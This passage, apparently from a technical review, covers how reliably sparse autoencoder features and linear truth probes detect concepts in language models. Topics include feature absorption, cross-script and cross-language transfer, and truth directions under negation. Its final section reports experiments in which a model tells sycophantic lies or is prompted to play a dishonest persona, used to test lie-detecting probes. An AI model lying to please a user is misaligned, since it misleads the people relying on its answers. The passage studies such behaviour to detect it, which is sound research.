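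Misses can also result from geometry. A simple SAE feature fires on every activation on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one such feature can detect a concept perfectly only if a flat boundary can separate all inputs with the concept from those without it. If the inputs with the concept lie in the middle of the others, a feature that fires on all of them will also fire on some inputs without the concept. Moving the boundary to exclude those inputs will make the feature miss some inputs with the concept, whatever the sparsity penalty.

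### Using several features as one detector

A single feature may not cover a whole concept. When the Anthropic team looked at passages that their brain-sciences feature had missed, they found other features that fired on them, including one that fires very close to the word "brain". Different features tended to respond to different groups of passages, as if each covered a subtopic. The team concluded that the sensitivity of a single feature is a poor guide to how much an SAE captures about a concept. They also reported that interpretable features, even in combination, could not account for every clear instance of a concept.

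A group of features can be more sensitive than its members, but whether it is less precise depends on how much their hits and false alarms overlap. Suppose a million passages include 1,000 with the concept, and each of ten features fires on 100 of those and on 100 others. Each feature has a sensitivity of 10% and a precision of 50%. Suppose also that the group counts the concept as present whenever any of the ten fires. If no two features fire on the same passage, the group has 1,000 hits and 1,000 false alarms, so its sensitivity is 100% and its precision is still 50%. If the hits overlap and cover only 600 passages, but the false alarms don't overlap, sensitivity is 60% and precision falls to 38%.

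Requiring all the features in a group to fire has the opposite effect, removing false alarms but adding misses, since the group doesn't fire if any one member doesn't. Zhang and colleagues show that such groups can pick out some concepts that no single feature can. This rule suits broad features that each fire on too many inputs, but it would make detection worse for a concept that an SAE has split across several features.

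Choosing the members is a further difficulty. With labelled examples, a tester can train a probe on several features at once, but then the probe may be doing most of the work. Huang and colleagues trained probes on groups of neurons with similar descriptions and on groups of random neurons:

| Neurons in the group | F1, similar descriptions | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
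| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the descriptions hardly mattered. A good score for a group therefore shows that the group's activations contain information about the concept, but not that each member tracks part of it. Comparing the group with the same number of random features is an easy way to tell the difference.

Absorption makes groups unwieldy too. To fill the gaps in "starts with S", an auditor would have to add the feature for "short" and one for every other absorbed word, in effect compiling a word list. The group would still miss any word left off the list. The group idea is a persuasive account of how an SAE stores a concept, but it doesn't help an auditor who has checked one feature and found that it didn't fire. The auditor would have to choose the group in advance and measure its sensitivity on new examples, just as for a single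 feature.

### Training SAEs to keep general features

Another approach is to change the training so that it no longer rewards a feature for staying silent when its concept is present. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 entries had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536.

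In the toy case, suppose the smallest dictionary includes the general "starts with S" entry but not the one for "short". If the general feature doesn't fire on "short", the smallest dictionary's reconstruction is missing all of *s* + *h*, and the squared error is 2. If it fires, only *h* is missing, and the error is 1. Training therefore pushes the general feature toward firing on "short", even though the larger dictionary has a specific entry for that word.

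Bussmann and colleagues saw this difference in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 entries, one feature fired on female words and names, including "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 entries, the corresponding feature didn't fire on either name, and the names had their own features. A nested SAE with 25,000 entries had features for the names and a general feature that fired on them too. On the first-letter test in Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active features per token in each SAE, 49% of words were absorbed in a standard SAE and 5% in a nested one. The nested SAE also needed one feature per letter on average, while the standard one needed three. But the nested SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

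The smallest dictionaries in a nested SAE are narrow, and *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that narrow SAEs mix parts of related concepts into a single feature. Weighting the nested dictionaries differently in training reduced this mixing and improved several benchmark scores. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same useful features appear in every training run.

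A newer design, *Tree SAE* (2026), builds on the rule that a general feature must fire whenever one of its specific features does. The rule alone can't identify which features belong together. In one case, a pair satisfied the rule because the specific feature fired only where the supposed general feature was weakly active, but the text was unrelated to the general concept. The design therefore adds a second condition, based on how the features contribute to the reconstruction.

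It is less clear that nesting improves sensitivity in general. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with width in seven designs, including nested SAEs. This doesn't contradict the first-letter result, because that test covers 26 very general features, while Tian and colleagues averaged over a sample of all features. The nested objective mainly protects entries in the smaller dictionaries, but most entries belong only to the largest one or two, where they can probably still absorb one another.

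The most recent evidence suggests that general features may reappear without any change to the SAE's design. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained standard SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In each SAE, they looked for the best feature for words beginning with "a". The table shows that feature's sensitivity for three groups of these words in three of the SAEs.

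| Entries in the SAE | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the dip to limited capacity. If an SAE has only two features for dogs and cats, the best use of them is one for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so no feature fires on all pets. A third feature could represent pets in general, but a text about a dog would then need two active features, so the SAE must also allow enough features to be active at once. In the experiment, the SAE with 2,048 features allowed 32 to be active per text, while the largest SAE allowed 128. The dip disappeared when the team raised the limit for the smaller SAEs to 128, so the limit on active features probably contributed more to the dip than dictionary size did.

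This agrees with both earlier studies that allowing more active features reduces misses. It conflicts with Chanin and colleagues' view that changing an SAE's size and sparsity can't solve absorption. They found that first-letter features in SAEs with many active features tended to have high sensitivity but low precision, so false alarms had partly replaced the misses. Peng and colleagues found that F1, which counts both kinds of error, was on average highest in their two largest SAEs for letters, places and species. But they tested only embedding models, and nobody has yet shown the same recovery in the layers of a model that generates text.

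## Changing the wording, language or subject matter

A feature may detect its concept well in one body of text and much less well when the wording, language or topic changes. For example, a feature found in English web pages may be unreliable in Russian chat messages. Researchers have tested SAE features for this in two ways. In controlled rewriting, they change a sentence's form but not its meaning and check whether the feature still fires. In a transfer test, they choose a feature using one dataset and score it on another for nominally the same concept.

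Rewriting the original texts makes a failure easier to interpret because the labels and base rate stay the same. If half of the original sentences mention mice, so do half of the translations. Any change in the score must then come from the new form or from a bad translation. A transfer test is closer to how features are used in practice, but it may change the subject, format, text length, base rate and definition of the labels all at once, so a low score doesn't show which change was responsible.

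### The same sentences in two scripts

Serbs write their language in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one to the other without loss, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in script. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to test SAE features from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. The test used 300 sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected.

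Karne first compared the whole sets of features that fired on two versions of a sentence, dividing the number that fired on both by the number that fired on either. This ratio averaged 0.73 for Serbian in the two scripts, 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 for Serbian and Russian. For an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, which share only their meaning, it was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If 20 features fire on each text, 0.39 means the texts share about 11 features, and 0.13 means they share about 5. Many features therefore respond to something that is preserved in translation.

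The next step was to test these features one by one. A feature and a sentence went into the pool as a pair if the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Karne then looked up the feature's automatic description on Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, and dropped features whose description was about form, such as spelling or punctuation. For every other version of the sentence,

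miss rate = pairs in which the feature does not fire on that version / all pairs in the pool

The table gives the miss rates at the four layers for which Neuronpedia had descriptions, out of 62 layers in the model.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
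| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, but the way Karne chose the features exaggerates this gap. Suppose the SAE has one feature that fires on mice in English and Russian, and another that fires on mice in English and Serbian. Karne's method could select only the first, which would then count as missing Serbian. The English paraphrase and the Russian original also have an advantage, because each is a rewording of a text that Karne used to choose the features. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds.

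The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne chose the features using two other texts, one in Latin script and one in Cyrillic. The miss rates were practically equal at layer 16, but at layer 53 the Cyrillic rate was 1.35 times the Latin one (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The gap appeared in every group of topics, and a 12-billion-parameter version of the model had a similar one. In the smallest version, with a billion parameters, the features in a late layer missed 49% of the Latin sentences and 58% of the Cyrillic ones, compared with 6% of the English paraphrases.

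Karne suggests that the features do worse on forms of text that were rarer in training. English accounts for 40 to 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, Russian for 6 to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%, most of it probably in Latin script. Miss rates are higher for the rarer forms. But Karne didn't have the model's training data and inferred the explanation from these general web statistics. Cyrillic Serbian also takes more tokens than Latin, an average of 45 per sentence against 39.5, but this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in how far the feature sets overlapped. Token count is therefore unlikely to explain the miss rates either, although Karne didn't test this directly.

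### What counts as a miss

The miss rates don't measure how often a feature misses the concept in its description. Karne read 60 of the misses by hand. The description at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence at least partly contained the described concept in only 58%. In one clear miss, a feature described as "mice" did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice. Another feature, described as "emergency preparedness", fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence but not on the Cyrillic version. The sentence was about negotiators and prisoners' demands, so this miss is hardly a failure to detect emergency preparedness.

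Counting only the 58% of misses where the sentence contains the concept doesn't fully correct for this, because nobody has checked how many of the hits contain it. Suppose 35 of 100 pairs are misses, and about 20 of those are on sentences that contain the concept. If all 65 hits are also on such sentences, the feature misses 20 out of 85, or 24%. If only 58% of the hits are, it misses 20 out of 58, or 35%. This problem doesn't affect the two-script comparison, because any aspect of meaning that the feature responds to is present in both versions or in neither.

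Karne's method could also miss concepts that the model does represent. Karne read the features only at the last token of each sentence, usually a full stop, so a feature could fire on the Serbian word for mice, stop firing before the end, and count as a miss. Karne tried combining activations across tokens, but this blurred the difference between related and unrelated sentences. Karne also tested one feature at a time. When a feature doesn't fire on Serbian, the model may still represent the concept with another, much as a specific feature can absorb a general one.

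An earlier paper, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect of script on features that fire mainly on one language. When languages such as Hindi were rewritten in Latin letters, a largely different set of these features fired, and its overlap with the native-script set was typically below 0.3. Shuffling the words in each sentence mattered less, which suggests that these features depend more on characters and words than on grammar. The results differ from Karne's partly because a feature for Hindi is more likely to depend on the Hindi alphabet than a feature for mice is. Karne adds that models rarely see whole texts in romanised form, so romanising a text changes how familiar it is as well as its script. Serbian is a better test of script alone because both its scripts are in everyday use.

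### Paraphrases and the limit on active features

A paraphrase in the same language is a milder change, but it can still stop a feature from firing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. They used SAEs that score every feature on each input, keep the *k* highest, and set the rest to zero. In GPT-2, features that fired on at least half of all inputs nearly always fired on the paraphrase too. Features that fired on 0.5 to 5% of inputs did so 65% of the time in a small SAE with *k* = 32, and 58% of the time in a larger one with *k* = 128.

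To separate the effects of size and *k*, the team trained SAEs with every combination of three sizes and three values of *k*. Size made little difference, but raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the survival rate of the rarer features from 64% to 50%. The features that dropped out were mostly those that had ranked only just high enough to be kept. In one case, a feature fell from 128th, the last place allowed, to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

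This result may be compatible with the earlier finding that SAEs miss less when they allow more active features, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose a feature ranks 100th on a sentence and 140th on its paraphrase. With *k* = 32, it fires on neither, so it isn't counted. With *k* = 128, it fires on the original but not on the paraphrase, so it counts as a failure. A higher *k* can lower the survival rate by including weaker firings, even if no feature has become worse at detecting its concept. The rate also varies greatly between models. With the larger SAEs, the rarer features survived 93% of the time in a small Qwen model and 65% of the time in Gemma 2 9B.

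Some of these failures are harmless, because a feature that tracks a particular word should stop activating when a paraphrase removes that word. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding context or changing a prompt's wrapper changed the set of active features more than small local edits did.

### Answerable questions in five datasets

Transfer tests suit concepts that take such different forms in different settings that rewriting can't turn one form into another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, meaning whether a model can answer a question from what it has been given or already knows. They took an SAE with 131,000 entries for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and looked for the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. The search used 2,000 questions,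 half of them answerable, from SQuAD, a standard set of passages with questions about them. They then fitted a threshold for each of the best features and applied it unchanged to four other datasets.

On new SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate, and a linear probe trained on the model's activations was about 90% accurate. The table shows the results on other data, using features from the later of the two layers tested.

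| Dataset | Why a question is unanswerable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | The passage lacks the answer | A few features did as well as the probe |
| BoolQ | The passage belongs to a different yes/no question | The features did badly |
| Equations | One of the variables has no value | Several features and the probe did well |
| Celebrities | The person's name is made up | A few features did fairly well, the probe badly |

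Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD questions in five ways made no real difference, so the features weren't tied to one prompt. A lack of good features wasn't the problem either, because searching each dataset separately always turned up a feature with an accuracy above 80%, though not the ones found on SQuAD. These scores are unlikely to be due to luck, since if 131,000 features gave random answers to the 600 celebrity questions, the best of them would be right only about 59% of the time.

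Groups of up to five features did better than the best single feature on SQuAD, but no better on the other datasets. The linear probe was also unreliable, because its accuracy on the other datasets varied widely with the sample of SQuAD questions used to train it. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that probes that estimate a model's uncertainty also did worse on new datasets, and worse still on new tasks, so the problem isn't limited to SAEs.

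The celebrity questions show why poor transfer is hard to interpret. A typical example mentions an article about the actor Gerard Butler and asks for his age, which the text doesn't give. The dataset counts this as answerable because the model probably knows who Butler is. SQuAD counts a question as answerable only if the passage contains the answer, so by its definition every question in the celebrity dataset is unanswerable. A feature that tracked SQuAD's concept perfectly would be either inactive or active on all of them, and its accuracy would be about 50%. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual search fails to find features that generalise. Another possible explanation is that "answerable" names several concepts, each with its own features.

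### The "living rooms" feature

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, tests probes built from SAE features on eight tasks with altered inputs. To build each probe, the team picked the features whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without a concept, then trained a linear classifier on them. Three tasks used text in another language, three changed the form of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. The SAE probes often did worse on the altered inputs than linear probes trained directly on the activations, and the paper traces one failed transfer to a single feature.

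The team considered two explanations. The probes might have relied on irrelevant features that happened to match the labels in training, or on relevant features that stopped working on the altered inputs. To test the first, the team took eight-feature probes for three of the tasks, had OpenAI's o1 model rank the features by how relevant their descriptions were, and removed the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the probe for the third did better with all eight. These gains were far smaller than the losses on the altered inputs.

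The task that gained 0.024 was to detect the phrase "living room". Its top feature had the description "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". This feature alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French translations. If we treat the feature as either on or off, its AUROC is (1 + sensitivity − false-positive rate) / 2, so its sensitivity exceeded its false-positive rate by 98 percentage points in English and 28 in French.

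The team then translated only the phrase "living room" into 15 languages. The feature fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. The probe had failed because its best feature tracked an English expression, although nothing in the description suggested this.

The living-rooms feature's remaining AUROC of 0.64 may not reflect much ability to detect living rooms in French. Of the eight features, the one with the highest AUROC on the French text, 0.65, was described as being about scientific experiments and laboratory equipment. The team suspects that either the description was wrong or the French test set contained an accidental clue. Such a clue could also have raised the living-rooms feature's score.

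### Why some studies found good transfer

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained classifiers on SAE features to detect toxic comments in five languages. When they trained a classifier on English and tested it on another language, its F1 score was 15 to 20% lower than that of a classifier trained on that language. They describe this performance as reasonable, and it was better than when they translated the comments into English first. In an experiment that varied the amount of training data, the SAE classifiers had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for linear probes on the activations.

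The number of features explains part of the difference. Gallifant and colleagues' classifier used every feature in the SAE, at least 16,000 of them. For each feature, they summed the activations over all tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. If half of the features that respond to insults work only in English, the classifier can still use the other half in Russian. Its success shows that information about toxicity transfers between languages, but not that any particular feature does. Across all pairs of languages, small sets of selected features had a higher mean F1 than the full set and their scores varied less, although the full set reached the highest scores.

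Gallifant and colleagues' SAE classifiers used all the tokens in a comment, while their linear probes used only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues show how much this difference can favour an SAE, using ordinary test sets without any shift. The SAE probe was better on 2% of datasets when both methods read only the last token, and on 20% when only the SAE probe could use every token. This fell to 9% when the linear probe could use every token too. The difference in tokens affects the comparison between methods, but not the 15 to 20% loss between languages, which Gallifant and colleagues measured with the same kind of classifier throughout.

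The task probably also affects how well features carry over. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested SAE features as detectors of text about biological weapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they ask readers to treat as preliminary. According to Heindrich and colleagues, the features could carry over well to other languages in some settings, but performance could suffer if the model, the SAE and the classifier were trained on data in different formats. They call the task mostly lexical, meaning that particular words indicate the answer. Technical terms often look alike across languages, whereas an unanswerable equation and an unanswerable question about an actor have no words in common.

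Several other results suggest that features carry over widely. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports features for grammatical concepts that are shared across very different languages. Templeton and colleagues observed that features from an SAE trained only on text also responded to images, and that a feature for security vulnerabilities fired on both vulnerable code and discussions of vulnerabilities. They call these observations very preliminary. In vision models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on SAE features from photographs also worked on sketches and artistic renditions. Like the toxicity result, this shows that a set of features carries over but doesn't test the features individually.

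A feature can also fire across languages without tracking the meaning researchers have in mind. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active in at least four of six languages while a model solved problems. Some of them fired on the full stop or colon just before the answer. These fired in every language because the answers were always numbers and the punctuation hardly changed. Unrelated texts in the same format are a useful control, since a punctuation feature will fire on those too. The paper included this control, and the features were silent on about 95% of unrelated sentences at layer 53 but only about 78% at layer 16, so firing at layer 16 is weaker evidence that a feature recognised the content.

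### Reading a drop in the score

A feature may score lower on a new dataset because of a real limit of the feature, a different base rate, or labels that mean something else. The base rate is the easiest to check. A change in the base rate can alter F1 a great deal by itself, so one should compare sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately on the two datasets. If neither has changed, the feature is working as well as before.

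If the error rates have changed, the cause may be the threshold, since activations may be higher or lower overall in the new text. Accuracy and F1 depend on the threshold but AUROC doesn't, so if AUROC stays about the same while accuracy falls, a new threshold may be enough to fix the problem. Choosing one requires labelled examples from the new setting, which someone already using the feature may not have.

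To check the labels, one can read a sample of the apparent errors and judge them by the original definition. Suppose a feature detects insults, and the new dataset also counts friendly swearing as toxic. Of 100 comments labeled toxic, 50 are insults, and the feature fires on 40 of those and none of the others. Its sensitivity to the new labels is 40%, but its sensitivity to insults is still 80%. Someone who needs to catch swearing has to find another feature, but the drop doesn't show that this one has stopped detecting insults.

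If reading the errors confirms that the concept is present but the feature doesn't fire, the limit is real, and controlled rewriting can help to locate it. If the feature missed a French sentence, for example, one can translate it into English and run the model again. If the feature now fires, the language was the problem; otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the subject or the style. The living-rooms case is convincing because the test left few alternative explanations. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or the threshold, the French texts were translations of labelled English ones, and the feature didn't fire on the French phrase by itself. The answerability results have more possible explanations because they are accuracies at a fixed threshold on datasets with different definitions.

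A steady or rising score needs the same checks, because a higher base rate can hide a failure. Suppose a feature has a false-positive rate of 2% on two datasets, but its sensitivity is 80% on the first and 70% on the second. If the concept is present in 5% of inputs in the first dataset and 50% in the second, F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.81 even though the feature misses a larger share of the inputs with the concept.

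## Testing directions for truth across tasks

A truth direction is a direction along which a language model's activations are higher for true statements than for false ones. Researchers have probably tried to detect truth this way more often than any other concept, partly because a reliable detector could expose falsehoods in a model's output. A direction fitted on one set of simple statements usually separates true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind. On other datasets, its AUROC can be anywhere from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the result of a test depends heavily on which datasets the tester picks.

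### Fitting a direction

The simplest method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives the difference-of-means direction. Logistic regression, the other common method, finds the direction whose projection best predicts the training labels.

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions even when every label is right, as Marks and Tegmark explain in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Suppose *t* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, another property *f* is equally likely to be 2 or −2 whether or not the statement is true, and the activation is (*t* + *f*, *f*). The average activation is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference-of-means direction is (1, 0). The projection onto it is *t* + *f*, which ranks a random true statement above a random false one only 75% of the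 time. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). The projection onto that is *t* + *f* − *f* = *t*, which ranks every true statement above every false one.

However, the logistic regression direction cancels a property that may behave differently in other datasets. If the activations in a second dataset are (*t*, *g*), where *g* is also 2 or −2, the difference-of-means direction is always right and the logistic regression direction has an AUROC of 0.75. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on LLaMA-2 models, the two methods transferred about equally well to new datasets, but changing activations along the difference-of-means directions affected the models' answers more.

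The direction also depends on what one compares the true statements with. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) fitted directions on fifty multiple-choice science questions. In Gemma 2 2B, a direction fitted to the difference between questions with their correct answers and the same questions with no answer picked the right option 27.6% of the time, barely better than guessing among four. It mostly captured whether an answer was present. A direction fitted to the difference between correct and incorrect answers picked the right option 66.5% of the time.

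### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Researchers normally fit a direction on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. This catches a probe that has memorised individual examples, but both parts share the same template and accidental clues. In one of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, made up of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France," the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a sentence is 0.85. With "not" inserted in every sentence, the correlation is −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". A direction that tracks how probable the text is, rather than whether it is true, would pass the held-out test on the original sentences and do badly on the negated ones.

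A flexible probe can also learn a task by itself, using activations only to recognise the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by training probes on random labels. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. In the control task, each word was assigned a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence of what the activations encode.

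Later papers questioned how to interpret the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a random labelling of words looks nothing like natural language and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so the task measures the activations as well as the probe.

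The main limitation of a random-label control for truth is that it breaks the labels' link with every property at once. A direction for probable text would therefore beat the control just as easily as a direction for truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a different control with the same limitation. When it replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones, the AUROC of the truth probes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. This shows that the probes relied on something the model had learned, but not necessarily truth.

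A control is more informative if it holds fixed a clue that the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Success is more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by 0.28 AUROC on average in one model and 0.26 in another.

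### Negated sentences

The dispute over truth directions began when Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier truth probes on negated versions of the original statements. Accuracy dropped by roughly 20%, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025). Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner datasets and reported that probes could transfer between topics and sentence structures. But they also found that, at one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for negated versions of those statements. They suggested that the model represents both truth and a "close association" between the things mentioned, such as Paris and France.

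In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. Along one, true statements are higher whether or not the sentence is negated. Along the other, true statements are higher in affirmative sentences and lower in negated ones. A toy example shows how a direction can then reverse. Let the first coordinate stand for truth and the second for close association:

| Sentence | Activation | Projection onto (1, 2) |
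|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 |

If we fit a direction on the two affirmative sentences, the difference of means is (2, 4), which points the same way as (1, 2). This direction ranks the affirmative sentences correctly and the negated ones in reverse, so its AUROC is 1 on the affirmative pair and 0 on the negated pair. If we fit on all four sentences, the second coordinate's opposite associations with truth cancel, and the difference of means is (2, 0), which ranks both pairs correctly.

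The reversal happens because association is the larger coordinate. If its size were 1 instead of 2, the affirmative direction would be (1, 1), and both negated sentences would project to 0. If its size were 0.5, the affirmative direction would rank the negated sentences correctly. The cosine similarity between directions fitted separately on affirmative and negated sentences is −0.6 when the size is 2, and would be 0 at size 1 and 0.6 at size 0.5.

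Real models go through much the same sequence from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a probe on affirmative city sentences at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they transferred well in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general direction explained about 10%. The two shares were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the model's processing, and that results from a single layer can mislead.

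This complicates Bao and colleagues' finding that stronger models represent truth more consistently. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and used activations from only one layer of each model. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12 or 13, close to the point where the two directions are equally strong, so some of the failures might disappear a few layers later.

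### Transfer between tasks

Changing the task can alter far more of the input than adding a negation does. Azizian and colleagues had models answer questions from seven datasets, covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. They labelled each answer as right or wrong and trained a linear probe on each dataset. Probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but mostly failed between dissimilar ones, such as biology and mathematics. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and no weighted combination of the six individual probes closed the gap.

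Azizian and colleagues call the probes nearly orthogonal, but they use the term for any cosine similarity below 0.5, which allows angles as small as 60 degrees. Two random directions in a layer of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so probes with a similarity of 0.3 still share something. Armstrong and colleagues found directions closer to orthogonal in the usual sense. In two small models, their directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions had cosine similarities between −0.15 and 0.15, although a third model showed partial alignment.

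Bao and colleagues were more positive about transfer. They trained probes on simple statements from all six topics, including negations, and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. They also helped filter Llama 3.1 8B's own answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted four-fifths of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all the answers.

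One likely reason for the disagreement is that a probe can predict whether a model's own answer is right by judging how hard the question is. In a mathematics dataset, for example, long problems may lead to more mistakes. A probe that recognises long problems will do well on that dataset and fail on biology, even if the model also has a direction for truth. Judging difficulty doesn't help on Bao and colleagues' version of MMLU, where each question appears once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. Even a perfect detector of what a model represents as true will mark the model's own mistaken answer as correct if the model represents that answer as true.

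Directions fitted on easy statements can also fail on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues built sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a two-city version had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on that version. The model therefore contained usable information about whether the statement was true, but the direction from the easier task captured little of it. For simple facts, asking the model whether the statement was correct also changed the directions, making them almost orthogonal to those fitted without the question.

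### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes in Llama 3.3 70B on a wider range of truths. They used five types of statement: those true or false by definition, by logic, by common ethical standards, within a work of fiction, or as facts about the world. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. For example, probes trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

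Two additional datasets were about lying. In the first, the model answered science questions, then answered them again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. Switching to the expert's answer counted as a sycophantic lie. In the second, the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user would expect false statements and a *true* statement counted as the lie. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the lying datasets. A probe trained on the dishonest-person dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types.

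An AUROC of 0.28 is worse than chance, so the probe did carry information about truth, but with the sign reversed. Flipping its output would give an AUROC of 0.72. We would expect this if the probe had partly learned literal truth from a dataset whose labels are reversed. The ordinary probes' 0.55 is harder to explain. On the dishonest-person dataset, a probe for literal truth should have scored near 0 and a probe for what the prompt calls for should have scored near 1, so the ordinary probes probably mixed the two or tracked neither.

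A probe trained on all seven datasets together performed well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists and that training on a single dataset fails to find it. But the probe could instead have learned a sum of several narrow directions. Suppose true and false statements differ only along the first of three coordinates in biology, only along the second in history, and only along the third in law. The direction (1, 1, 0) then separates true from false perfectly in biology and history, even though the two subjects have no truth direction in common, and performs at chance in law. Ruling this out requires testing the probe on a kind of statement that was absent from training.

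The labels of the dishonest-person dataset also limit what the joint direction can represent. Projections onto it have to be high for true statements under an ordinary prompt and for false statements when the prompt asks for dishonesty, so the direction can't track literal truth. Something like "fits what the user expects" describes it better.

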